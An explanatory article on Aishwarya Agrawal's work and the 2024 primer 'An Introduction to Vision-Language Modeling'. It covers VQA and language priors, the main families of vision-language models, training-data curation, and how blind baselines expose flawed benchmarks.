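# Aishwarya Agrawal and "An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling" (2024)

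## What the primer is and what Agrawal contributed to it

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images and text. Given a photograph of people in a park, one VLM may write the caption "a group of young people playing a game of Frisbee", while another can only pick that caption from a list. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, the question might be "What is the mustache made of?" for an image of a woman whose false mustache is made of bananas.

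Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of this task, in which people may ask anything about the picture and the answer need not come from a fixed list. Until then, researchers had mostly tested computer vision with fixed categories, such as dog or cat. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning*, Aishwarya Agrawal explained the problem with this by imagining herself blind and in need of help. She would want to ask about whatever came up, in ordinary language. The researchers also built a dataset, also named VQA, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers from human annotators. To get good questions, they asked crowd workers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that any human could answer by looking at the picture, but not without it.

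That last condition proved hard to enforce. Most bananas are yellow, so "What color is the banana?" can usually be answered without the picture. A *language prior* is what one can guess about the right answer from the text alone. Researchers measure how much such priors help by testing a *blind model*, which gets the text of a test item but not its image. The blind model that Agrawal and colleagues trained scored 50.39% on the open-ended questions, about seven points below the 57.75% of their best model with the image. On questions beginning "How many", the image features added nothing. On a different portion of the test data, people scored 83.30% with the images and 40.81% without them. The blind model therefore seems to have beaten people who couldn't see the images. The natural explanation is that it had learned patterns specific to this dataset, such as "yes" being the more common answer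 to yes/no questions, in addition to anything like common sense.

### The primer and its four parts

Nine years later, the field had grown enough that newcomers needed an introduction. Bordes, Pang and colleagues wrote *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) for anyone who would like to enter the field. The primer has 41 authors, most of them at Meta, and appeared in May 2024, though Meta's research site lists it under 5 June. They state that it is not a survey. For example, they describe only a few of the VLMs built on existing language models because, they say, all of them work on the same principle.

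Meta's page lists no revised edition of the primer. The newest work in the reference list, such as Meta's image-and-text model Chameleon, dates from the month the primer came out. At the end of 2026, the text is two and a half years old.

The first of the primer's four parts sorts VLMs into four families. Contrastive training pulls matching image and text representations together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Masking hides parts of an image or text and trains the model to fill them in. Generative models produce whole images or texts. The last family connects an existing language model to an existing image encoder and trains little more than the connection between them. The second part is a guide to training that covers data, software, hardware, and ways of linking words to the right parts of an image. The third part covers evaluation.

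The fourth part, on video, is by far the shortest. It raises a problem similar to language priors, which is that a model can answer some questions about a video correctly without understanding anything that unfolds over time. For example, a single frame of a football match is enough to answer "Which sport are people playing?" Models did worse on tests that do require this understanding. When asked whether the motion in a synthetic video obeyed the laws of physics (a ball that suddenly vanishes does not), video models at the time did no better than chance, while humans got more than 80% right.

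The primer's material on safety is almost entirely in the third part, under the heading "Approaches for Responsible VLM Evaluation", and most of it concerns measurement. Researchers can look for social bias by counting how often a model matches faces of different races, genders and ages to labels such as "thief" or "criminal", or by examining which words and images lie close together in the model's internal representations. A section on hallucination covers tests for whether a model describes objects that are not in the picture.

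To test for memorization, the tester takes a caption from the training data and searches a separate public set of images for those the model places closest to it. The tester uses the objects in these images to predict what the original training photograph contained, then repeats the procedure with a second model that never saw that photograph and caption. If the first model recovers more of the objects than the second, the difference is evidence of memorization, because general knowledge about which things appear together would have helped both models equally.

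Bordes and colleagues devote about a page to red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful output through a model's public interface. They draw much of it from work on text-only chatbots and image generators, as a guide to what testers of VLMs might expect. They include one sentence on what to do once a red team has found a problem. Readers who want methods for making a VLM safe, rather than for testing whether it is, will need other sources.

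### Agrawal's career

Agrawal helped found the line of research that the primer introduces. The extended version of the 2015 VQA paper lists her first and notes that the first three authors contributed equally. The primer cites the conference version, which lists Stanislaw Antol first and her second. She was at Virginia Tech in 2015, and finished her PhD at Georgia Tech in August 2019 under Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, who also co-wrote the VQA paper. As she told Scallan, the models of the time made too little use of the image and relied on biases in the dataset's language. She spent much of her PhD countering this with new architectures, training objectives and evaluation protocols.

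According to her profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where she is a core academic member, Aishwarya Agrawal worked full time at DeepMind from August 2019 to December 2020. She is now an assistant professor at Université de Montréal and spends one day a week as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

In 2025 Agrawal shared the Mark Everingham Prize, which the computer vision community gives for unselfish service to its other members, for work unrelated to the primer. Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) presents the award as recognition of her work in particular. The fuller citation on the VQA project's website awards it to "The VQA Series of Challenges", the competitions that grew out of the dataset, and names Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Batra, Parikh and other contributors.

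### Who wrote what

There is little direct evidence of what Agrawal contributed to the primer. Its main text has no statement of individual contributions, and a list of acronyms and the references follow the conclusion. The primer lists its 41 authors in three groups (core, additional and senior contributors), in random order within each group. Agrawal is thirty-eighth, which suggests that she was a senior contributor, but a senior contributor may have drafted whole pages or only commented on other people's drafts.

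Outsiders can't determine who did what on the primer, but other papers of Agrawal's list each author's contributions. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022), which tests how VQA models perform on unfamiliar datasets, ends with such a list covering all seven authors. Agrawal initiated and designed the project, ran experiments and analyses on the official code of one of the two models, and did a significant share of the writing. Ivana Kajić managed the technical infrastructure, and Anita Gergely led the human evaluation.

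The remaining evidence is indirect, and the obvious place to look for it is the primer's section on VQA. Besides the 2015 paper, that section cites three later papers of Agrawal's. The primer appears to follow the abstract of one of them, *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023), nearly step by step. According to the abstract, the standard score worked well while test data resembled training data, but the community has since moved towards models that answer freely and towards unfamiliar test data. Under those conditions the score is too strict ("overly stringent" in the abstract, "too stringent" in the primer) and makes models look worse than they are, so the paper proposes using a language model to grade the answers.

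This passage may be Agrawal's work, but Oscar Mañas could also have written it, with or without her help, from the abstract of a paper on which he is first author. Mañas is the seventh author of the primer. According to the website of MAIR Lab, Agrawal's group, he has been a PhD student there since September 2021.

Several other passages fit the same pattern. The section on language biases closely follows the introduction of a paper on language priors by Zhiqiu Lin, the primer's eighth author. The memorization test described above comes from research led by Bargav Jayaraman, the tenth author. In the VQA section, a paragraph on when a model should decline to answer relies on a paper co-written by Suzanne Petryk, the sixth author. Contributors seem to have written about what they knew best, so even the VQA section probably had more than one writer. All of this is inferred from citations and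 wording, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

The reference list contains only one paper with Agrawal as first author, the *Reassessing* study. It omits her 2018 paper on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of the VQA data designed to expose models that rely on language priors, although that paper would have fit naturally in the section on language biases. The primer also discusses training with deliberately wrong captions and the flaws of automatic scores for captions, but it doesn't cite her group's earlier work on either subject. These omissions also suggest that she may not have gone over those sections closely, but this evidence is weak too, because senior researchers sometimes hold back from promoting their own papers.

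Agrawal co-authored the primer with forty other people, and its account of VQA draws on research that she did or supervised. Joint authorship doesn't show that she holds every view in it, so quoting a line as "Agrawal argues" would go beyond the evidence.

### Her priorities in her own name

Agrawal's own talks are a better guide to what she thinks. She organizes one of them, *Advancing Multimodal Vision-Language Learning*, around compositional reasoning, robust automatic evaluation, and cultural understanding. The slides are undated, but they list students "joining in Fall 2024" and a paper under submission at NeurIPS, which suggests they date from mid-2024, within months of the primer.

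Compositional reasoning means working out how the parts of a scene fit together, for example telling "the dog is on the left and the cat is on the right" from the reverse. The slides largely match the primer on this topic, and the primer has a section on testing it. The slides add results from VisMin, a benchmark from her group built on pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as white wine in the glasses instead of red. Models did well on objects, fairly well on attributes like color, and badly on counting and spatial relations. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on the spatial questions.

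Agrawal and the primer again agree a good deal on evaluation, and both recommend a language model as judge for VQA. Agrawal is more critical of the automatic scores for captions, though. Her slides show a book titled "topology". CLIPScore, a popular measure of how well a caption fits an image, gives the correct caption 0.62 and a caption with the title "muffin" 0.74. Bordes and colleagues mention only that CLIPScore can be no better than CLIP, the model it uses.

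The talk and the primer differ mainly on culture, which takes up a third of the talk's outline but has no section in the primer. The primer treats differences between groups of people as a matter of bias by gender, skin tone or ethnicity. Agrawal asks whether a model can recognize what is in pictures from outside North America and Europe. Her group recruited annotators from different countries to write questions that would be easy for people from their own culture but not for outsiders. The models did better on questions about North America than on those about Africa and Asia. Even GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook naan for khakhra, another Indian bread.

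These concerns were still present in a talk abstract that MS2Discovery (2025), a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, posted in November 2025. The abstract gives counting, spatial relations and the accurate representation of different cultures as examples of tasks on which VLMs "still fail embarrassingly". The primer also lists the first two among the problems for which its authors knew of no single simple fix.

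Three months later, however, she told Scallan that models had mastered basic perception skills and that researchers had moved on to bigger questions. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, since most people would call counting a basic perception skill. Perhaps she meant object recognition, where progress has been greatest, or perhaps she was speaking more generally than one would in an abstract. The bigger questions she named include culture and how to train models on less data, because university labs struggle to develop models that need millions or billions of examples. The primer makes a similar point in its conclusion, which says that the cost of computing and data keeps most researchers from training a VLM from scratch.

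## Choosing a model family and training data

A lab's budget largely determines which kind of VLM it can train. OpenAI and others used more than 500 graphics processors (GPUs) to train contrastive models, and Bordes and colleagues estimate that renting that many would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They think 64 GPUs and about $10,000 should be enough to train such a model on hundreds of millions of images if the data are good. Connecting two existing models is cheaper. MiniGPT-4, which links an existing image encoder to the language model Vicuna, needed four GPUs for about ten hours in its main round of training.

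The four families overlap, and many models combine them, so a lab is often choosing ingredients more than a type.

### Contrastive models

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. Training adjusts both encoders so that matching images and captions get similar vectors and mismatched ones don't. CLIP measures this with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

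The training objective has the name InfoNCE. For image *i*, whose own caption is *j*, in a batch with *N* captions, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the image and a caption, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The closer it gets to 1, the lower the loss.

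Suppose there are three captions, and the right one has a similarity of 0.9 to the image while the wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 2.46, 1.35 and 1.11, so the right caption gets a probability of 2.46/4.91, or 0.50, and the loss is 0.69. At temperature 0.1, the exponentials are 8,103, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability rises to 0.997 and the loss falls to 0.003, although the similarities haven't changed.

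A low temperature amplifies small differences in similarity, which is necessary when batches are large. OpenAI trained CLIP with 32,768 pairs per batch. At temperature 1, the right caption in a batch that size would get a probability of only about 0.0002, even if its similarity to the image were 1 and every other caption's were −1.

The other captions in the batch are also the only wrong answers the model trains on. In a small batch, most of them are easy to reject, which is why contrastive training works best with large batches. SigLIP, a later model, replaces the single choice among *N* captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair, and does better than CLIP on smaller batches.

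After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to recognize. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tench", and picks the one closest to the image. But CLIP can only choose among the captions it is given, so it is the wrong model for describing a picture. Bordes and colleagues recommend it for finding images that match a word, and as a base for testing new training criteria or architectures.

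*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* misstates CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object. It says that a "ResNet-101 CLIP" reached 76.2%, matching a ResNet trained on ImageNet's own labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 76.2% belongs to CLIP's best model, a vision transformer named ViT-L/14@336px. CLIP with a ResNet-101 as its image encoder scored 62.2%, so anyone who chose that version because of the primer would get 14 points less than they expected. The mistake probably comes from a figure that compares the best CLIP model with an ordinary ResNet-101 of the same accuracy.

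### Masking and generative models

FLAVA, a masking model, has one encoder for images, another for text and a third that combines the two. It was trained on 70 million public image-text pairs. A masking model learns by filling in gaps, so it doesn't need wrong captions for comparison. It can therefore learn from each example independently, which allows small batches, and it has no temperature to tune. But it may need a decoder to turn its vectors back into pixels or words, and training the decoder takes extra computation. Bordes and colleagues don't name a task for which masking alone is the best choice, and they note that many models use it alongside a contrastive loss, as FLAVA does.

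Confusingly, "An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling" also uses "masking" to mean dropping random patches of each image so the network has less to process, which saves money. Its $10,000 estimate assumes this kind of masking for the larger models.

Among the generative models, CoCa adds a caption-writing decoder to a contrastive model. CM3leon converts a 256-by-256-pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, much as a language model splits text into pieces of words, so one network can predict both text and image tokens. Bordes and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because people can check what the model has learned about a word by having it draw what the word describes. Generative models also require the most compute to train.

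A model that only generates images from text can also classify images. The user estimates how probable the image is given each of several captions, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each caption. Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, classify well this way, but they need hundreds or thousands of passes through the network for a single test image.

This advice is most dated on models trained on several media from the start. The primer describes one, Meta's Chameleon, a single network trained from scratch on text, images and code, and mentions that training it stably was hard. But it doesn't treat such models as a separate option to choose from. Google had already built its Gemini models along these lines, and Meta did so again with Llama 4 in 2025. Few university labs could afford to follow them, so most of the primer's readers are still realistically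 choosing between a modest contrastive model and a pair of pretrained ones.

### Connecting two frozen models

In *MAPL*, Mañas, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) showed that a pair of pretrained models can need little additional training. They froze CLIP's image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so neither changed. They trained only a small network between the two, with 3.4 million parameters. The work comes from Agrawal's group, and she is its last author.

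CLIP's encoder describes an image with 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The mapping network shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. It then adds 32 vectors of its own, exchanges information among all the vectors, and keeps only the 32 it added. Finally, it expands them to 4,096 numbers each, the size of the vectors that GPT-J uses for words. GPT-J then receives the image as if it were 32 words at the start of a sentence. During training, the system predicts the image's caption, and the error signal passes back through the frozen language model to the mapping network. Training took about four hours on four GPUs, with 374,000 captioned images.

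MAPL could answer questions about images although it had trained only on captions. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 45.13% on VQAv2, the second version of the VQA dataset. Mañas and colleagues compared it with Frozen, an earlier model that leaves the language model unchanged but trains an image encoder from scratch. Their reconstruction of Frozen, with the same language model and data, scored 37.80%. A blind version of MAPL, with zeros in place of the images, scored 35.01%. The images clearly helped, but GPT-J could get most of the score by guessing from the text.

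The primer's main warning about pretrained backbones is that the combined model inherits the language model's hallucinations and biases. If a language model strongly associates kitchens with refrigerators, it may mention one that isn't in the photograph, and a small mapping network has limited ability to prevent this. Mañas and colleagues also list inherited social, gender and racial bias as a risk. They found in a few examples that adding an image changed GPT-J's usual answers considerably, but left open how much of the bias survives. Correcting these defects may use up some of the money saved on training.

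Training fewer parameters on less data also reduces accuracy. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, MAPL scored 13.84% without worked examples, compared with 50.60% for DeepMind's Flamingo, which has 10.2 billion trainable parameters and used more than 2 billion training examples.

### Filtering and balancing

Training data matter a great deal for every model family. *DataComp* (2023) measured their effect by holding everything else fixed. Participants choose data from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web (or bring their own), train CLIP with a standard program, and test the model on 38 datasets. In the original experiments, a ViT-L/14 model trained on the best selection reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's model of the same design trained with the same amount of computation.

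Selecting training data usually starts with simple rules. Most web captions are alt text, the descriptions websites attach to images, and much of it is useless. Curators drop captions that mention too little, images that are too small or oddly shaped, and pairs whose caption mentions none of the objects a classifier finds in the image. They also drop images with the caption printed on them, since a model could match those by reading the text instead of learning what things look like. Removing captions that aren't in English is also common, but it now looks doubtful because later researchers got better classification by translating those captions into English.

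The next step is to rank the remaining pairs by CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's embeddings of an image and its caption, and to discard the lowest. Bordes and colleagues count this among the most effective methods, though CLIPScore is an imperfect measure of captions. MAPL is a small example of the trade-off between quality and quantity. Trained on the best-matching 0.4 million pairs of a web dataset, it averaged 23.84% on four question-answering tests. With the best 1 million it averaged 25.19%, and with all 2.7 million only 22.18%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences are only suggestive.

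After filtering, a few subjects still dominate the dataset. *Demystifying CLIP Data* introduced MetaCLIP in 2023 as a reconstruction of OpenAI's own method. MetaCLIP reduces the imbalance using 500,000 search terms from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. It finds the captions that match each term and keeps at most about 20,000 per term. A term with 1,000,000 matches keeps 2% of them, while a term with 5,000 keeps them all, so the ratio between the two falls from 200:1 to 4:1.

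Before balancing, the 3.2% of terms with more than 20,000 matches accounted for 94.5% of the 5.6 billion matches. Capping those 16,000 terms at 20,000 matches each cuts their share to roughly half, with about 320 million matches against about 310 million for all the other terms. With the same model size and 400 million pairs each, a model trained on MetaCLIP's data scored 70.8% on ImageNet, and one trained on CLIP's data scored 68.3%. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the rule to microscope images with a cap of 5,000.

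### Concept frequency and the meaning of "zero-shot"

Balancing helps rare concepts only up to a point, because a cap can't add examples that the web doesn't contain. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's performance on a concept relates to the concept's frequency in training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of classification, image retrieval and image generation. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in five training datasets where the caption named the concept and an image tagger detected it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

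Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain took several times as many examples as the last. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird added ten points, another ten would take a total of 10,000 pictures.

Models still did better on frequent concepts after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million, which suggests that near-copies of the test images aren't the only cause. Another possible explanation is that rare things are harder to recognize, as a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a cat. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts. This counts against that explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the same researchers found that image generators draw rare things badly.

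They also built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, but the gap was smaller for the larger models.

Because of these results, Bordes and colleagues doubt that "zero-shot" is the right name for such tests. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, but its training data very likely included many photographs of tench with the word "tench" in the caption, which is close to training on the label. The doubt is stronger when curators select training images for their resemblance to ImageNet, as one *DataComp* method does, and then report accuracy on ImageNet. A high score still means that the model will recognize those objects, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle things absent from its training data.

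*Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) bases its method of collecting data on the dependence on frequency. Its EntityNet dataset has 32.7 million images, collected using a knowledge graph, a database of things and how they relate. A small CLIP model trained on it scored 61.5% on ImageNet, against 63.4% for OpenAI's version, which used 400 million images and 22 times the computation. The EntityNet model did better on ImageNet's living things and much better on a test of 200 bird species (79.5% against 51.8%), but worse on the remaining ImageNet categories. This looks like a good choice for a lab with a definite purpose and little money, as long as the lab knows in advance which concepts it will need.

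### What people leave out of captions

The last two steps change the captions themselves, because selecting among existing captions can't add information that all of them lack. In one, a captioning model replaces poor alt text with its own descriptions. Bordes and colleagues report that mixing real and synthetic captions works well, but that the benefit levels off in large datasets because machine-written captions are less varied than human ones. The other step is to pay people to write captions. Because this is so expensive, Bordes and colleagues consider it better suited to testing and fine-tuning (a final round of training on a smaller dataset) than to the main training. One such dataset has captions of more than 1,000 words, but for only 7,805 images.

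Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give a reason to spend the money anyway. People rarely mention what a reader doesn't need to know, a habit linguists call reporting bias. Someone posting a picture of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", and won't add that the cat is on the left or that there are no parrots. The researchers searched LAION, a web dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs, for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimated that 0.1% of captions say where one thing is relative to another, 0.1% say what is absent, 0.2% place the scene before or after some event, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

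CLIP models trained on this data did about as badly as one would expect from these numbers. The largest scored 28.4% on a test of position, where guessing would score 25%. On negation it scored 12.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. In that test, three captions deny something the object has, and the correct one denies something it lacks, so a model that ignores the word "not" will tend to choose wrongly. Across 32 models of different sizes, more data and computation did not improve results on position or time and barely improved them on negation. Counting improved, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

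The title of their paper is stronger than some of their results support. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% on position, and OpenAI's o1 got 97.0% on time and 64.7% on negation. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Google and OpenAI don't publish the models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or deliberate data collection made the difference. Qwen2-VL got 98.3% on position with only 7 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't explain that result. The case against scale is strongest for contrastive models trained on ordinary web captions.

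Synthetic captions don't solve the problem. GPT-4 generated much of the training data for the VLM LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to mention counts and positions. It mentioned them more often than human captioners who had no such instructions, but many of the statements were wrong, such as "left of" when the picture showed the reverse.

Instructions worked better on human annotators, whom Kamath and colleagues asked to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, a widely used caption dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% contained a statement about time. When annotators were asked to include these, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Asking for counts and positions produced more of both but had little effect on statements about time, and requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention.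 A lab that wants its model to handle negation therefore has to ask annotators to use it in their captions.

It is less clear how much this improves a finished model. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to collect a large dataset, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, using an existing set of counting questions to raise the share of counting data to 39%. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

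## Checking whether a test needs the image

A higher score on counting questions is evidence of better counting only if the model needs the images to answer them. Bordes and colleagues warn that many tests don't meet this condition. For example, in the original VQA dataset, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. In several newer tests that require a model to pick the right caption for an image, it can often succeed by picking the caption that reads better.

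### Uneven answers in VQA

The clock example comes from *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) by Goyal, Khot and colleagues. Crowd workers wrote VQA's questions while looking at the image, and people seldom ask about a clock when there isn't one. Other question openings also made the answer easy to guess. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was 87% accurate, and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is".

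Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not solve this. Questions that begin "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. If a dataset had two clock questions for every five of these, half of its answers would be "yes", but a blind model could answer "yes" about clocks and "no" about standing men and be right 77% of the time. P(answer) would be even, but P(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the question, would not. P(answer | question) has to be even for a model to need the image to do better than chance.

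Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the data question by question. They showed a crowd worker a question, its answer, and the 24 images most similar to the original, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images.

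The balance is imperfect. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new image had the same answer as the old one.

A model trained on only the questions from the old data scored 48.21% on the old data and 41.40% on the balanced data. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also used the images, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. It lost nearly as much as the question-only model, which suggests that it relied on many of the same priors. When both models were trained on the balanced data, the question-only model scored 43.01% and the competition winner 59.14%, so the advantage of using the image grew from 12 points on the old data to 16 on the balanced data.

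A blind score of 43% is still high, but VQA v2 scores each question separately, so a model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair can get one of the two right.

### Different priors in training and test

VQA v2 still has similar answers in its training and test data, so a model can do better on the test by learning patterns in the training answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by dividing the data differently. The primer leaves out this paper, which introduced VQA-CP and was presented at a conference in 2018.

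They first grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog goes in another. They then put each group into either the training data or the test data. If "white" is the usual color in training, the test questions are about things of other colors. To keep the test fair, they split the groups so that nearly all the words and answers in the test also appeared in training.

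The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on the rearranged version. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.02% to 24.96%, and the 2016 competition winner fell from 59.71% to 36.33%. On yes/no questions the winner got 41.01%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. It had learned which answer usually followed each kind of question, and those answers were usually wrong in the test.

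The winner did use the images, though. It led the question-only model by 20 points on the rearranged data, compared with 17 on the ordinary data. It seems to have followed the prior too often when the image pointed to a different answer. The simplest model with images led the question-only model by less than four points.

VQA-CP is hard to apply to current models. It requires training a model on one part of the data and testing it on the other, and only the company that develops a commercial VLM can change its training data. Most newer benchmarks also include only test questions.

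### Captions that give themselves away

Caption-matching tests were supposed to show whether models understand how the parts of a scene relate to each other. ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order) takes a true caption and swaps its parts, so that "a horse eating grass" becomes "grass eating a horse". The model passes if it scores the original higher. Swapping can easily produce thousands of negative captions, but many of them describe things that never happen, and a model can reject those without using the image.

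In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model can do on such tests without seeing the images. They gave BLIP, a model that writes captions, random noise in place of each image. The probability BLIP then assigns to a caption estimates P(text), or how likely the caption is without the image. Their blind model picks the most likely caption. The table compares its scores with those of OpenAI's CLIP, which did see the images. Crepe and VL-CheckList are two similar tests, and the ranges show scores across the parts of each test.

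| Test | Chance (%) | BLIP without the image (%) | CLIP with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 87.6 | 59.0 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 80.7 | 62.0 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20.0 | 98.6 | 46.0 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20.0 | 99.1 | 60.0 |
| Crepe | 16.7 | 55.4–69.7 | 22.3–28.8 |
| VL-CheckList | 50.0 | 58.7–75.9 | 63.1–81.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 70.9–77.1 | 63.3–80.8 |

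The word-order tests depend least on the image. Their negative captions are scrambled sentences like "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads". On the Flickr30k version, BLIP scored 99.5% with the image, only 0.4 points more than without it.

To try to fix this, SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible negative captions. Two text-only models scored about 50% on it, no better than chance, but blind BLIP scored more than 70%. BLIP was trained on image captions, so it probably models typical captions better than a general language model does. Even if one blind model scores at chance on a test, another may therefore score well above it.

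### Correcting for the prior

Language priors can also cost a model points. When the negative captions are realistic, a model may choose one because it describes something more common. Lin and colleagues correct for this by scoring each caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{text})^{\alpha}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, by which P(text | image) is proportional to P(image | text) × P(text). The second factor reflects how common the caption was in training, and dividing by it leaves only how well the caption fits the image. At α = 0 there is no correction, and at α = 1 the prior drops out completely.

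Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, and the false caption says that they are cooking, which is more usual there. The true caption might have a probability of 0.0010 given the image and 0.0002 without it, and the false one 0.0012 and 0.0006. At α = 0, the false caption scores higher, by 0.0012 to 0.0010. At α = 1, the score is how many times more likely the image makes each caption, so the true caption scores higher, by 5 (0.0010/0.0002) to 2 (0.0012/0.0006). With these numbers, any α above about 0.17 reverses the result.

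The best α depends on the test. On ImageNet, with category names as captions, setting α to 1 raised BLIP's accuracy from 18.6% to 36.2%. On ARO's scrambled Flickr30k captions, the same setting cut the score from 99.5% to 44.5%, because most of the original score had come from the prior. An intermediate α worked best on the part of SugarCrepe where the negative captions add something to the true one. BLIP scored 91.0% there without correction, 85.9% at α = 1, and 97.4% at the best value, which Lin and colleagues found using examples with known answers.

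### Paired images

The correction changes a model's choices but not the test. A more thorough remedy is to give the negative caption its own image. Each example in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and a matching caption for each. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model earns a point on the text score only if it chooses the right caption for both images.

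A blind model can't tell the images apart, so it picks the same caption for both. One choice is right and the other wrong, and its text score is 0 because both must be right. Choosing at random for each image would give 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. For the image score, the model chooses between the two images for each caption, so chance is also 25%. The group score requires all four choices to be right, which a model that assigned random scores to the four combinations would achieve one time in six. CLIP got 31.3% for text, 11.0% for images and 8.8% for the group, so its image and group scores were below chance.

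Winoground is also hard for reasons that have little to do with vision. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites research finding that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain odd or barely grammatical text. On the "pragmatics" subset, crowd workers had a group score of only 41%. A low Winoground score is therefore weaker evidence of poor vision than it first seems.

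Real photographs for such pairs are hard to find. Bordes and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which in photographs is always on a table. A model can choose "the coffee cup is on top of the table" over "under the table" without using the image. A fair test needs a picture of a cup under a table, but taking such pictures for thousands of objects and positions would be very expensive.

"An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling" recommends synthetic images instead, such as those in PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics), an earlier project of Bordes's. PUG builds up each scene one element at a time. The researchers first check whether the model can match the background to its caption. Next they add an animal and check whether the model recognizes it there. Then they move the animal to the left or right and ask which side it is on. If the model fails only at the last step, the reason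 can't be that it didn't recognize the animal. VLMs at the time did no better than chance on left and right. The drawback of synthetic images is that a model may do better or worse on real photographs.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on unusual pictures made with image generators. Each question comes with three images, each with a different answer, and only one of those answers is what people would expect from the text. A model that always gave the expected answer would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o scored 66.17%, while humans were nearly perfect.

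### Blind tests of recent benchmarks

Models can still answer many questions in several widely used benchmarks without seeing the image, the same fault that researchers found in VQA. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. On average, the models answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. The researchers then removed every yes/no question that the models got right more than 80% of the time without the image, and every other question that they got right more than 50% of the time. This eliminated 9,465 of the 23,250 questions, or 40.7%.

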